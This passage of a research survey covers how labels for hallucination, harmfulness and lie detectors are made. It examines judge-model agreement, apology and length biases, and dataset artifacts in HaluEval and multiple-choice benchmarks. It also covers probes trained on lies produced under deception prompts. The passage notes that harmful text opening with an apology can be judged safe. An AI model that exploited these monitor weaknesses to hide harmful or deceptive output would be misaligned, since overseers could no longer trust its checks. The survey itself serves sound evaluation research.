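| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

On questions a judge had itself answered incorrectly, its kappa was at most 0.18 without a reference and between 0.56 and 0.81 with an expert's answer in the prompt. The reference mattered more than the size of the judge. Over all questions, the small Qwen model with a reference (0.63) did better than GPT-4o without one (0.47).

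A judge can also write its own answer first and use it as the reference, but this doesn't supply knowledge the judge lacks. The effect was clearest when GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses. Using its own reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't, presumably because GPT-4o was comparing both responses with a wrong answer.

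To test wrong references directly, the team edited each of the experts' answers to include an error that changed the result. This comparison used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that its answers could also serve as references. The kappas across the five judges were as follows.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
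| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer with an error added | 0.21 |

The altered references led judges to mark correct responses as incorrect. The prompt stated that the reference was always right, and the judges mostly graded accordingly. GPT-4o sometimes graded against the reference, for example when the reference swapped the definitions of two American retirement products. An unrelated reference did little harm overall, probably because it contained nothing that a judge could mistake for the answer.

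The margins of error for the expert and verified references overlap, so a researcher can probably let a model draft the references and pay people only to check them. Some of the benefit of a reference may come from the study's design, since the annotators saw the same references and had instructions to follow them. But the design doesn't readily explain why judges without a reference did so much worse on the questions they had got wrong.

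Newer judges also depend on the reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared marks from models and people on school and textbook questions. GPT-5.2's average error was 13.1% of the available marks without the official solution and 8.3% with it, while individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 5.1%. Every model had a higher error with a deliberately false solution than with no solution. In many of these cases, the model gave a correct answer almost no marks.

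Average agreement over a whole dataset can hide a judge's failure on hard questions. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 responses. 900 are to questions it can answer, and 45 of those are bad. The other 100 are to questions it can't answer, and 60 of those are bad. The judge labels the first group correctly and marks everything in the second group good. Its labels match human labels on 940 responses, or 94%, but it misses 60 of the 105 bad ones. Kappa is lower, at 0.57, but doesn't show where the errors are. The researcher would have to report agreement separately for hard questions to find them.

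The questions that the studied model gets wrong are often hard for the judge model too, especially if the judge is the same model or a closely related one. A detector trained on the judge's labels would then learn to classify errors that neither model can recognise as good responses.

The judge in this example errs only by accepting bad responses, and judges usually err in the same direction in practice. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges without a reference tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Requiring an explanation doesn't always prevent this. In the cases *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined, judges scoring students' mathematical solutions against a rubric were too generous when the approach looked plausible or the final answer was right. In two cases, the judge named the student's main error but still gave too high a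 score.

### Refusals and abstentions

A judge can often sort responses into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, but a detector usually needs two labels, so the researcher has to decide which label refusals get. *CHORD* groups responses that explicitly abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", with correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts a refusal as a hallucination.

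Suppose a model gives 500 correct answers, 300 wrong ones and 200 abstentions. The table shows how the choice changes the dataset and the score of a useless detector that flags every abstention and nothing else. The AUROC counts a tie between two responses as half.

| Treatment of abstentions | Bad responses | AUROC of the useless detector |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled good | 300 of 1,000 | 0.36 |
| Labelled bad | 500 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
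| Excluded | 300 of 800 | 0.50 |

If abstentions count as bad, a detector can score 0.70 by recognising a few stock phrases that models use to abstain, even if it cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. If abstentions count as good, the same phrases are evidence of a good response, so a detector trained under one rule will score worse under the other. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the papers treated abstentions the same way.

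Whether a refusal should count as good or bad depends on the detector's purpose. A detector that warns of false statements shouldn't flag "I don't know", which makes no false claim about the subject, but a company that counts unanswered customer questions might want it flagged. For some questions, refusing is the right response. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) uses a set of synthetic questions for which the judge labels each response as either a refusal or a hallucination, so a refusal is the only good outcome.

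Harmfulness labels usually treat a refusal as good. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also counts incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical text as safe. This suits the aim of finding text that could help someone do harm, but it puts refusals, useful answers and gibberish in the same class. If the model refuses most dangerous requests, a detector trained on these labels could score well just by recognising refusals.

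Keeping the grader's original verdicts avoids committing to one rule for converting them into good or bad labels. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented functions and packages in code, records refusals as a separate outcome. Its judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses (kappa 0.91) and identified every refusal. The human labellers first worked without seeing the judge's verdicts but then re-examined every disagreement, which may have raised the agreement.

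### Biases a detector can learn

Judges also react to wording that doesn't affect whether a response is bad. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 4,606 responses to safety-related prompts. They paired each response with a copy altered in ways that didn't affect safety and asked the judges which was safer, so the right verdict was always a tie. In one example, the original is a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the copy opens with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before giving the same tweets.

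The table shows the results for six of the judges. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the altered copy, minus the percentage in which it preferred the original.

| Judge | Apology added | Fake source added | Same content, longer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −10 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −4 | −14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −16 | −12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | −19 | +8 |
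| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | +8 |

These effects are large partly because the two texts were otherwise the same. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant altered only one model's responses. An apology changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and longer wording changed it by less than 2.5. Swapping the order of the two responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points. Panels of judges were less affected, but even the best panels reacted to the alterations.

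A judge's bias matters most for training if its cause is visible in the response. Bias from the order of responses matters less, because a detector sees one response at a time and researchers who use comparisons can randomise the order. Bias towards apologies matters more, because if a judge marks apologetic responses as safe, the detector can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety and then miss a harmful response that begins with one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured preferences between pairs, so we don't know how much an apology affects the judge when it labels each response separately as good or bad.

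Valjakka and colleagues found that judges make more mistakes on naturally long answers. Length can therefore become a cue even when the judge has no preference for it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test doesn't measure this effect because their longer versions kept the same meaning.

Judges may also favour their own output. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted incorrect responses more often when they had written them. The difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written, and smaller when it had an expert's reference. In a dataset with responses from several models, the judge would label too many of its own responses good, and a detector could learn to recognise that model's style. If all the responses come from the judge's own model, its general style doesn't distinguish good labels from bad ones, but more of the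 errors are labelled good.

### The case for using a judge

The main alternatives to a language model judge are either worse or far more expensive. A judge can label any response from a new model, whatever its wording, for the cost of a model call. *HALP* (2026) used GPT-4 to label training data for a probe that predicts hallucinations in models that read images. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of a 200-response sample. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, the judge agreed with people on all 200 responses when it only had to separate refusals from hallucinations. It agreed on 86.7% of 120 responses when it had to decide whether an answer was plausible, which is harder to define.

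Judges also tend to agree with people better than word-overlap rules do. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people labelled 200 answers from a Mistral model to questions that users had typed into Google. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with these labels, GPT-4o mini scored 0.72 and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 scored 0.14. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary data.

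Much of the judges' advantage over overlap rules depends on having a reference. When Krumdick and colleagues used the experts' answers to choose the correct response from a pair, ROUGE had a kappa of 0.26 and the best embedding model 0.35. Every judge given the same answers in its prompt did better than both. Without them, some judges did no better than the overlap rules. A verified reference also takes little work per label, since the 200 references covered 1,200 responses and can be reused for any number of further models.

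### Harmfulness labels

A request for help with a crime has no reference answer, so the judge is given a written policy to apply, or just a word such as "unsafe" to interpret. The label should depend on the response as well as the request, even though labelling the request alone would be easier, because a model can refuse a dangerous request or give a harmful response to an innocent-looking one. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found only weak agreement between labels for prompts alone and labels for prompts with their responses.

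For that study, Gemini labelled 42,000 prompt-response pairs, and two people labelled 1,050 of them as a check. Gemini agreed with the first person on 95.4% (kappa 0.83). The two people agreed with each other less often, on 92.6% (kappa 0.66), because the second was stricter. The 42,000 labels therefore follow a standard close to the first person's. A judge that matched the second person would have labelled more of the responses bad.

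Other studies of plainly harmful requests report similar agreement. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator judged whether 185 responses gave usable harmful help, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.86. A rule that searched for fixed phrases labelled fewer than 1% of the responses unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used the majority vote of three judges, which matched human labels about 94% of the time across several languages.

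Agreement is lower when the harm depends on the situation. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had two experts assess responses from a model acting as a mental-health counsellor. The judge agreed with them on 78–87% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39, even though the researchers excluded responses that an expert rated neutral.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six judges on two kinds of harm. One set of 300 requests asked for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as hiring. The other set had 56 requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two labellers.

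The judges' agreement on whether an English response was safe, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for the violence set and −0.04, slightly below chance, for the advice set. Raw agreement on the advice set was still 74%, because most judges labelled nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The judges were applying different policies, and the prompt didn't specify which one to use. They could agree more easily on the violence set because GPT-4o mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers.

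The team also had GPT-4o mini reword each advice response in ten ways while keeping its facts and overall assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the original and reworded versions the same safety label 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Some rewordings made the advice more assertive or more cautious, which could reasonably affect its safety, so not all of the disagreement is error. Translation also caused inconsistencies. For example, Gemini labelled a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings but labelled the English original safe, though it lacked them too. The study had no human labels, so it measured how consistent the judges were but couldn't show which were right.

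For some of these responses, there may be no right label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, separate two sources of disagreement between annotators. Some of it is noise from inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, which better procedures can reduce. The rest comes from differences in experience and belief, and is expected when people judge whether a text is toxic or sexist. Experts also disagree when grading facts. In the released labels of *No Free Labels*, one annotator marked a GPT-4o response about pension plans correct and two marked it "not sure". More research could settle that disagreement, but not one about whether a joke is offensive.

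If three of five annotators call a response harmful, the majority label is "bad", just as it would be if all five had. A detector trained on that label learns the majority view of one group of annotators. If the researcher instead keeps the share of annotators who called the response harmful, 0.6, the detector can learn to estimate what share of the group would object to a response. Kraus and Kroll argue that for subjective tasks the annotators should represent the people who will use the system.

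A more detailed rubric would raise agreement, but the labels might then stop matching what people mean by harm. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which researchers, after much effort, got their annotators to agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

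## What does a classifier learn from ready-made wrong answers?

Ready-made wrong answers are already labelled, so they need no grader, and the same labels can be used for every model studied. Their weakness is that they were usually written for a different purpose or by a different method from the right answers.

Training rewards a classifier for telling right answers from wrong ones, however it does so. If the wrong answers are longer or wordier, it can separate them by length or style without learning anything about truth. Such a difference is a construction artifact, because it comes from how the dataset was made and not from what makes a response bad.

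### A length rule for HaluEval

The clearest example is *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a popular dataset of invented errors. It uses 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and their short answers. The researchers gave ChatGPT each question, its right answer and some relevant facts, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described four ways to go wrong: contradict the facts, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a conclusion that the facts don't support. ChatGPT wrote two candidates per question and then picked the more plausible one. For example, one question is about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the invented one is "Labour Party".

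Unlike those two answers, most pairs in the dataset don't look alike. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) decided against using HaluEval in their own benchmark. They found that the invented answers averaged 66 characters and the clean ones 14. About 90% of the clean answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the invented ones.

Suppose a detector flags every answer of 25 characters or more. On 10,000 pairs, it catches 9,500 of the invented answers and wrongly flags 1,000 of the clean ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on bad and on good responses, is

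$$\frac{0.95 + 0.90}{2} = 0.925.$$

The rule uses neither the question nor a language model. Among the earlier answers about Australia, it would pass "Sydney." and flag "The capital is Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1927."

A more general formula shows how much a dataset gives away. Take any property $A$ that a response's text can have, such as containing at least 25 characters. Let $P_{\text{bad}}(A)$ and $P_{\text{good}}(A)$ be the shares of bad and good responses that have it. The largest difference between the two shares, over all possible properties, is the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$. It fixes the highest balanced accuracy that any classifier could reach from the response alone:

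$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A \bigl|P_{\text{bad}}(A) - P_{\text{good}}(A)\bigr|, \qquad \text{best balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

For the length property the difference is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the best possible accuracy on HaluEval's question-answering part is at least 0.925. Using style as well could raise this bound but not lower it.

The prompt probably caused much of the length difference. It allowed ChatGPT to make the invented answer about five words longer than the right one, but didn't include an instruction to make it shorter. Five English words are roughly 30 characters and the average gap is 52 characters, so ChatGPT seems to have often exceeded the limit. The two sets of answers also come from different sources. Friel and Sanyal describe the right answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, but Li, Cheng and colleagues took them from HotpotQA. A classifier could therefore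 learn to tell HotpotQA's terse answers from ChatGPT's prose.

Li, Cheng and colleagues believed that their dataset, HaluEval, was difficult. They showed several models one answer chosen at random from each pair and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time and GPT-3 49.2%, and the team suggested that the invented answers closely resembled the true ones. But a classifier trained on the labels can learn to treat length as a sign of falsehood, while a prompted model has no labels to learn this from. Low scores from prompted models therefore don't show that a dataset is safe for training. One fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.66 to 0.67 on the natural errors in another dataset, TRIVIA+.

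Some of the labels are also doubtful, even though the invented answers were generated to be wrong. If the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60", the prompt allows "a highway in Kentucky" as an invented answer because it is too general, but it is still true. Of the 3,109 invented answers that ChatGPT failed to recognise, 1,559 belonged to a type that Li, Cheng and colleagues describe as factually correct but in conflict with the context. Under the correctness criterion, some of those may have been mislabelled as bad.

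HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to user requests, with no deliberately invented errors. Three people labelled each response, and the labellers found hallucinations in 19.5%. A score "on HaluEval" can therefore refer to either kind of data, and the length rule applies only to the data with invented errors.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Ordinary multiple-choice distractors have similar problems. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, without seeing the question. They trained it on each dataset's training portion, or on a random half of the data if the dataset had no training portion, and tested it on the rest.

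The last column below corrects for guessing by dividing the classifier's margin over chance by the margin a perfect score would have. On MMLU, for example, that is (39 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 19%.

| Dataset | Guessing | Options only | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (filtered HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
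| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU, ten options) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 25% | 39% | 19% |

TruthfulQA's creators released a two-option version, with one right and one wrong answer, after other researchers showed that a model could often answer the four-option version by picking the odd one out. That shortcut doesn't work with two options, but the classifier still chose correctly 83% of the time, so it must have used some other difference between the true and false answers.

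GoldenSwag was also an attempt to repair a dataset, HellaSwag, on which a prompted model could score up to 70% without the question. It is a subset of HellaSwag with fewer such problems. Prompted models did worse on the subset, but the fine-tuned classifier's score rose from 87% to 93%. As with HaluEval, testing with prompted models did not reveal cues that a classifier could learn from labels.

Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the additional wrong ones, and the classifier covered 34% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 19% on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's questions are also harder, which may account for some of the change. In another case, a language model wrote all the questions and options for a replica of MMLU, working from documents. The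 classifier scored 61% on the replica and 39% on the original. Since a single model had written both the right and the wrong options, a difference in authorship can't explain that result. A model may phrase a fact differently from a falsehood it invents.

These percentages don't predict how a detector would perform, because the option-only classifier compares several answers and picks one, while a detector sees a single response and usually the question. The classifier's 83% on TruthfulQA almost exactly matches the accuracy of the best probe in *Inference-Time Intervention*. The tasks are too different for this match to prove that the probe used the same cues, but it does mean that a score of this size on TruthfulQA is weak evidence of a truth signal unless someone has measured how well a classifier can do from the text alone.

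A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three datasets. All the models did better than guessing, and GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models to find out how those models chose.

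Some of the reasoning was shallow. For example, one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow reasoning was more common when models chose the wrong answer. But models also recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or inferred what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose wrongly.

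Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its choice, although in one of three checks by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, GPT-5 could predict the selected option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. They also couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the questions. A bigger limitation is that they mainly analysed prompted models, while Chandak and colleagues trained theirs. Training raised Qwen3-4B's option-only accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41%. Even small text encoders, which seem unlikely to reconstruct a missing question, beat guessing after training. So option-only accuracy overstates the artifacts in a dataset, but inferring the question probably doesn't explain most of the gain from training.

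Not all of these strategies are useful to a truth detector. A model that rejects "rabbits eat mice" without seeing the question has recognised a false statement, which is what a truth detector is for. Inferring the question from a list of options doesn't help a detector that reads only one response. Favouring messy numbers relies on an artifact, whether the model sees one response or the whole list.

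### Do published detectors rely on these cues?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that construction artifacts explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 more models. Their control was a text-only baseline that measures word similarity without access to the model's activations. They treated a method's result as a possible artifact if its AUROC was within 0.05 of the baseline's.

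The table shows AUROCs for the baseline and five of the methods. DRIFT is the authors' own probe, trained on how activations change from layer to layer. The second probe is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with ten others sampled for the same question, and HaloScope looks for unusual activations without using labels. The fifth method is a probe trained on how much activations vary across ten samples.

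| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | none |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider HaluBench and RAGTruth clean and HaluEval and TruthfulQA contaminated, though TruthfulQA less so. If they are right, DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's probe do well on clean data, since each averaged 0.88 over 12 models on HaluBench. But nearly every method performed close to chance on RAGTruth, whose responses are based on retrieved documents and labelled by experts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also reran DRIFT on HaluEval with responses that the model had generated itself, and its AUROC fell from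 0.96 to 0.62.

The argument depends on the text-only baseline, which has a serious flaw. Its formula is

$$s = \cos\bigl(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{bad}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\bigr),$$

where $r_{\text{bad}}$ is the wrong answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer, and tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The formula needs both answers, which a detector in use never has. It also produces a single number for each pair. If both answers in a pair receive that number, the good and bad responses have identical sets of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

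The reported 0.98 must therefore come from some other calculation. The program may have compared each response with the reference, which is itself the right answer. If so, the baseline would succeed because it had the right answer to compare against, and its score wouldn't be evidence of a cue that a detector could find in a single response. The length figures from *ChainPoll* are better evidence of an artifact in HaluEval, because any detector can measure length.

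Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the problem to HaluEval's prompts, which they say contain both the right and the wrong answer. But Li, Cheng and colleagues describe a standard test that presents only one answer. They added the right answer only in a separate experiment, to see whether the contrast would help, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 49.2%. Researchers can therefore avoid putting both answers in the prompt, but the length difference remains in the data whatever prompt they use.

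Their account of HaluBench is also doubtful. They say its responses were freely generated and then labelled by a judge, which would make it a fair test of natural errors. But the text-only baseline, which needs a wrong answer paired with a reference, scores 0.77 on HaluBench. That requirement would explain why the baseline has no score on RAGTruth. Elsewhere in the paper, they put it at about 0.50 on both datasets. If 0.77 is right, the text alone reveals more about the labels in HaluBench than in TruthfulQA, which they count as contaminated.

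HaluBench was released with Lynx, a language model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) describes Lynx's training data as labelled responses from various language models, but that description doesn't cover how HaluBench's wrong answers were produced. Until that is known, the two probes' scores of 0.91 show only that the probes can separate HaluBench's two classes, not that they detect natural errors.

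The RAGTruth result has several possible explanations. *OpenHalDet* describes RAGTruth as responses with labels for whole cases and for individual words. The dataset is older than Llama-3.3-70B, so the model was processing responses written by other systems. The errors also differ in kind, because the labels depend on what the retrieved documents support and not on general knowledge. Either difference could make a probe fail, even if its success elsewhere did not depend on artifacts.

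The test set may also have been small. If the scores come from the held-out fifth of the 500 responses, guessing alone would produce AUROCs from about 0.38 to 0.62, so DRIFT's 0.47 and the best label-free method's 0.57 could both be chance. The activation-variance score of 0.78 is well outside that range, and it contradicts the paper's statement that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

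Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table meant to verify them, and 0.64 in a table on transfer between datasets. On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, it is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT beats the baseline by only 0.04. A gap that small may be an artifact by the authors' own threshold, but they count the result as genuine.

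The paper's general claim is still plausible. HaluEval's length gap is large enough to support a very high score, and DRIFT's fall to 0.62 on the model's own responses is what we would expect if it had relied on the invented text. But that rerun changed the errors and their labels as well as the style, so the fall doesn't isolate the artifact's effect. A sounder control would be a classifier trained on the text of single responses, with the same labels and test set as the probe. The probe's score would need an explanation beyond surface cues only if it were higher than the text classifier's.

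### Choosing better distractors

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) summarises exam writers' long-standing rules that a distractor should be truly wrong, offer no shortcut, and not be too easy to rule out. A distractor used to train a detector should also be a mistake that the studied model might make.

A distractor that is too easy teaches the classifier a coarse distinction. If the wrong answer to the question about Australia's capital were "a bicycle", the classifier would only have to detect that the answer doesn't fit the question. It could score well on such data and still fail to distinguish Canberra from Sydney.

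A distractor may also be correct. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber cite a study of commonsense questions in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing well. The stored answer is "accomplished", but people preferred "proud". The share of wrong labels could be lower than 20%, since a plausible answer isn't always correct, but "proud" is hardly a false answer. Questions that ask for the best option have the same problem, because a distractor can be true but less suitable than the stored answer. If a researcher takes that distractor out of the list and labels it "bad", the classifier learns to flag a true statement.

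Distractors that the studied model would never write introduce a different cue, their low probability under that model. Friel and Sanyal found this effect in SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries from 24 older systems. A few very weak systems produced many of the poorly rated summaries, and some of their text was close to gibberish. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, therefore correlated with the ratings for factual consistency (0.46) about as well as GPTScore, a purpose-built method.

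On Friel and Sanyal's own benchmark, which used ChatGPT's responses, GPTScore had an AUROC of only 0.52. They work for a company that sells a competing detector, so their choice of benchmark isn't neutral, but their explanation fits the data. The cue can also come from the good examples. They noticed that some of the accurate biographies in a machine-written set were Wikipedia pages that the model had memorised word for word. A detector based on probability could score these highly because they were memorised, and so appear to detect truth. Tests on sampled responses are still needed to show whether detectors trained on supplied errors work on a model's own mistakes.

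Differences in authorship are hard to remove by editing. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a language model generated the wrong ones, so a classifier can succeed by recognising machine-written text. Having one author write both helps only if that author phrases true and false answers alike, and the machine-written replica of MMLU suggests that language models phrase them differently.

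Individual questions are easier to repair than whole datasets. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong. The change removed one shortcut from one question, and GoldenSwag is a reason not to assume that the same approach will clean a whole dataset.

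A more systematic method is to use the right answer to one question as the wrong answer to another. Azaria and Mitchell's swaps between table rows came close to this. If every answer appears exactly once as good and once as bad, the two sets of answers are identical, and the total variation distance between them is zero. A classifier then has to use the question to do better than guessing.

The swap has to stay within one type of answer, or the classifier can learn that a year never answers a question about a city. Swapping also makes the wrong answers somewhat less plausible. In a dataset about national capitals, "Ottawa" can be the wrong answer for Australia because it is the right one for Canada. People and models are more likely to answer "Sydney" by mistake, but it isn't the capital of any country. If the researcher includes it, the classifier can learn that "Sydney" is always wrong.

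## Do detectors trained on supplied bad responses recognise spontaneous ones?

A language model can read the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in a dataset, write it when prompted to lie, or write it by mistake when asked for the capital. The correct label is "bad" in all three cases, but a probe uses the model's activations, which may differ between them.

When a model that would normally name "Canberra" as Australia's capital reads the supplied answer "Sydney", it may compute a conflict between the two. If a prompt tells the model to lie, its activations also reflect that instruction. When a model makes a real mistake, its activations may contain no trace of "Canberra", and so no conflict to detect. A probe trained on perfectly labelled false sentences can therefore still miss the model's own errors.

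### Factual errors

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7b-chat. The probe classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of the answers in eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those datasets.

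They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on kinds of task missing from the training data. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, and to 77% with a different model, Mistral-7B. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

But the test used only supplied answers and included none of the studied model's own mistakes. The wrong answers were existing distractors, altered facts or falsehoods written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so artifacts of their construction may have helped the probes. Some of what the probes learned was also specific to one dataset. On XSum, a set of news summaries, accuracy was 64% when the training data included no summaries, 66% with summaries from another dataset, and 90% after adding XSum's own training examples.

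Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested probes on sampled answers. They trained the probes on simple statements from Azaria and Mitchell and from Marks and Tegmark. On held-out statements about animals, probes trained this way ranked every true statement above every false one. They then sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B and applied a probe to them. Of these answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were correct.

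Those three percentages fix the rest. Out of every 10,000 sampled answers, the probe sorted them as follows.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 1,586 | 2,885 | 4,471 |
| Good answers | 388 | 5,141 | 5,529 |

The probe caught 35% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the good ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.64. About 80% of the answers it flagged were bad, so a flag is informative, but the probe missed most of the bad answers.

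Even this partial success may come largely from something other than detecting truth. Bao and colleagues do not report filtering questions by difficulty. Bad answers come mostly from hard questions, so a probe can beat guessing by detecting subjects unfamiliar to the model, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Servedio and colleagues trained a probe on sampled answers to questions chosen to remove most of this cue, and it reached only about 59% accuracy, although on an older model.

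In another experiment, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but did better than chance on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes may transfer better in current models than the older studies suggest, but this experiment used supplied statements, so it doesn't show how well they detect a model's own mistakes.

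### Lies labelled by their instructions

Lie detection needs a different label because researchers commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A wrong answer isn't a lie if the model knew no better one. The easiest way to collect lies is to ask for them. A researcher puts each question to the model with a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. One version of the prompt asks for honesty and another asks for deception. The researcher then labels everything the model writes after the deception prompt as a "lie".

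Such a label records what the researcher asked for, but the model may not have done it, as with other errors produced on request. For example, a model that tries to give a false answer may give the true one because it has the facts wrong.

Some training sets labelled this way contain no lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to train a well-known deception probe. Its examples are true scientific facts, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe doesn't use the last five tokens of each fact, so the words it does use could still lead to a true or a false ending. Those words are identical under both labels, so the probe can separate them only by the effect of the instruction.

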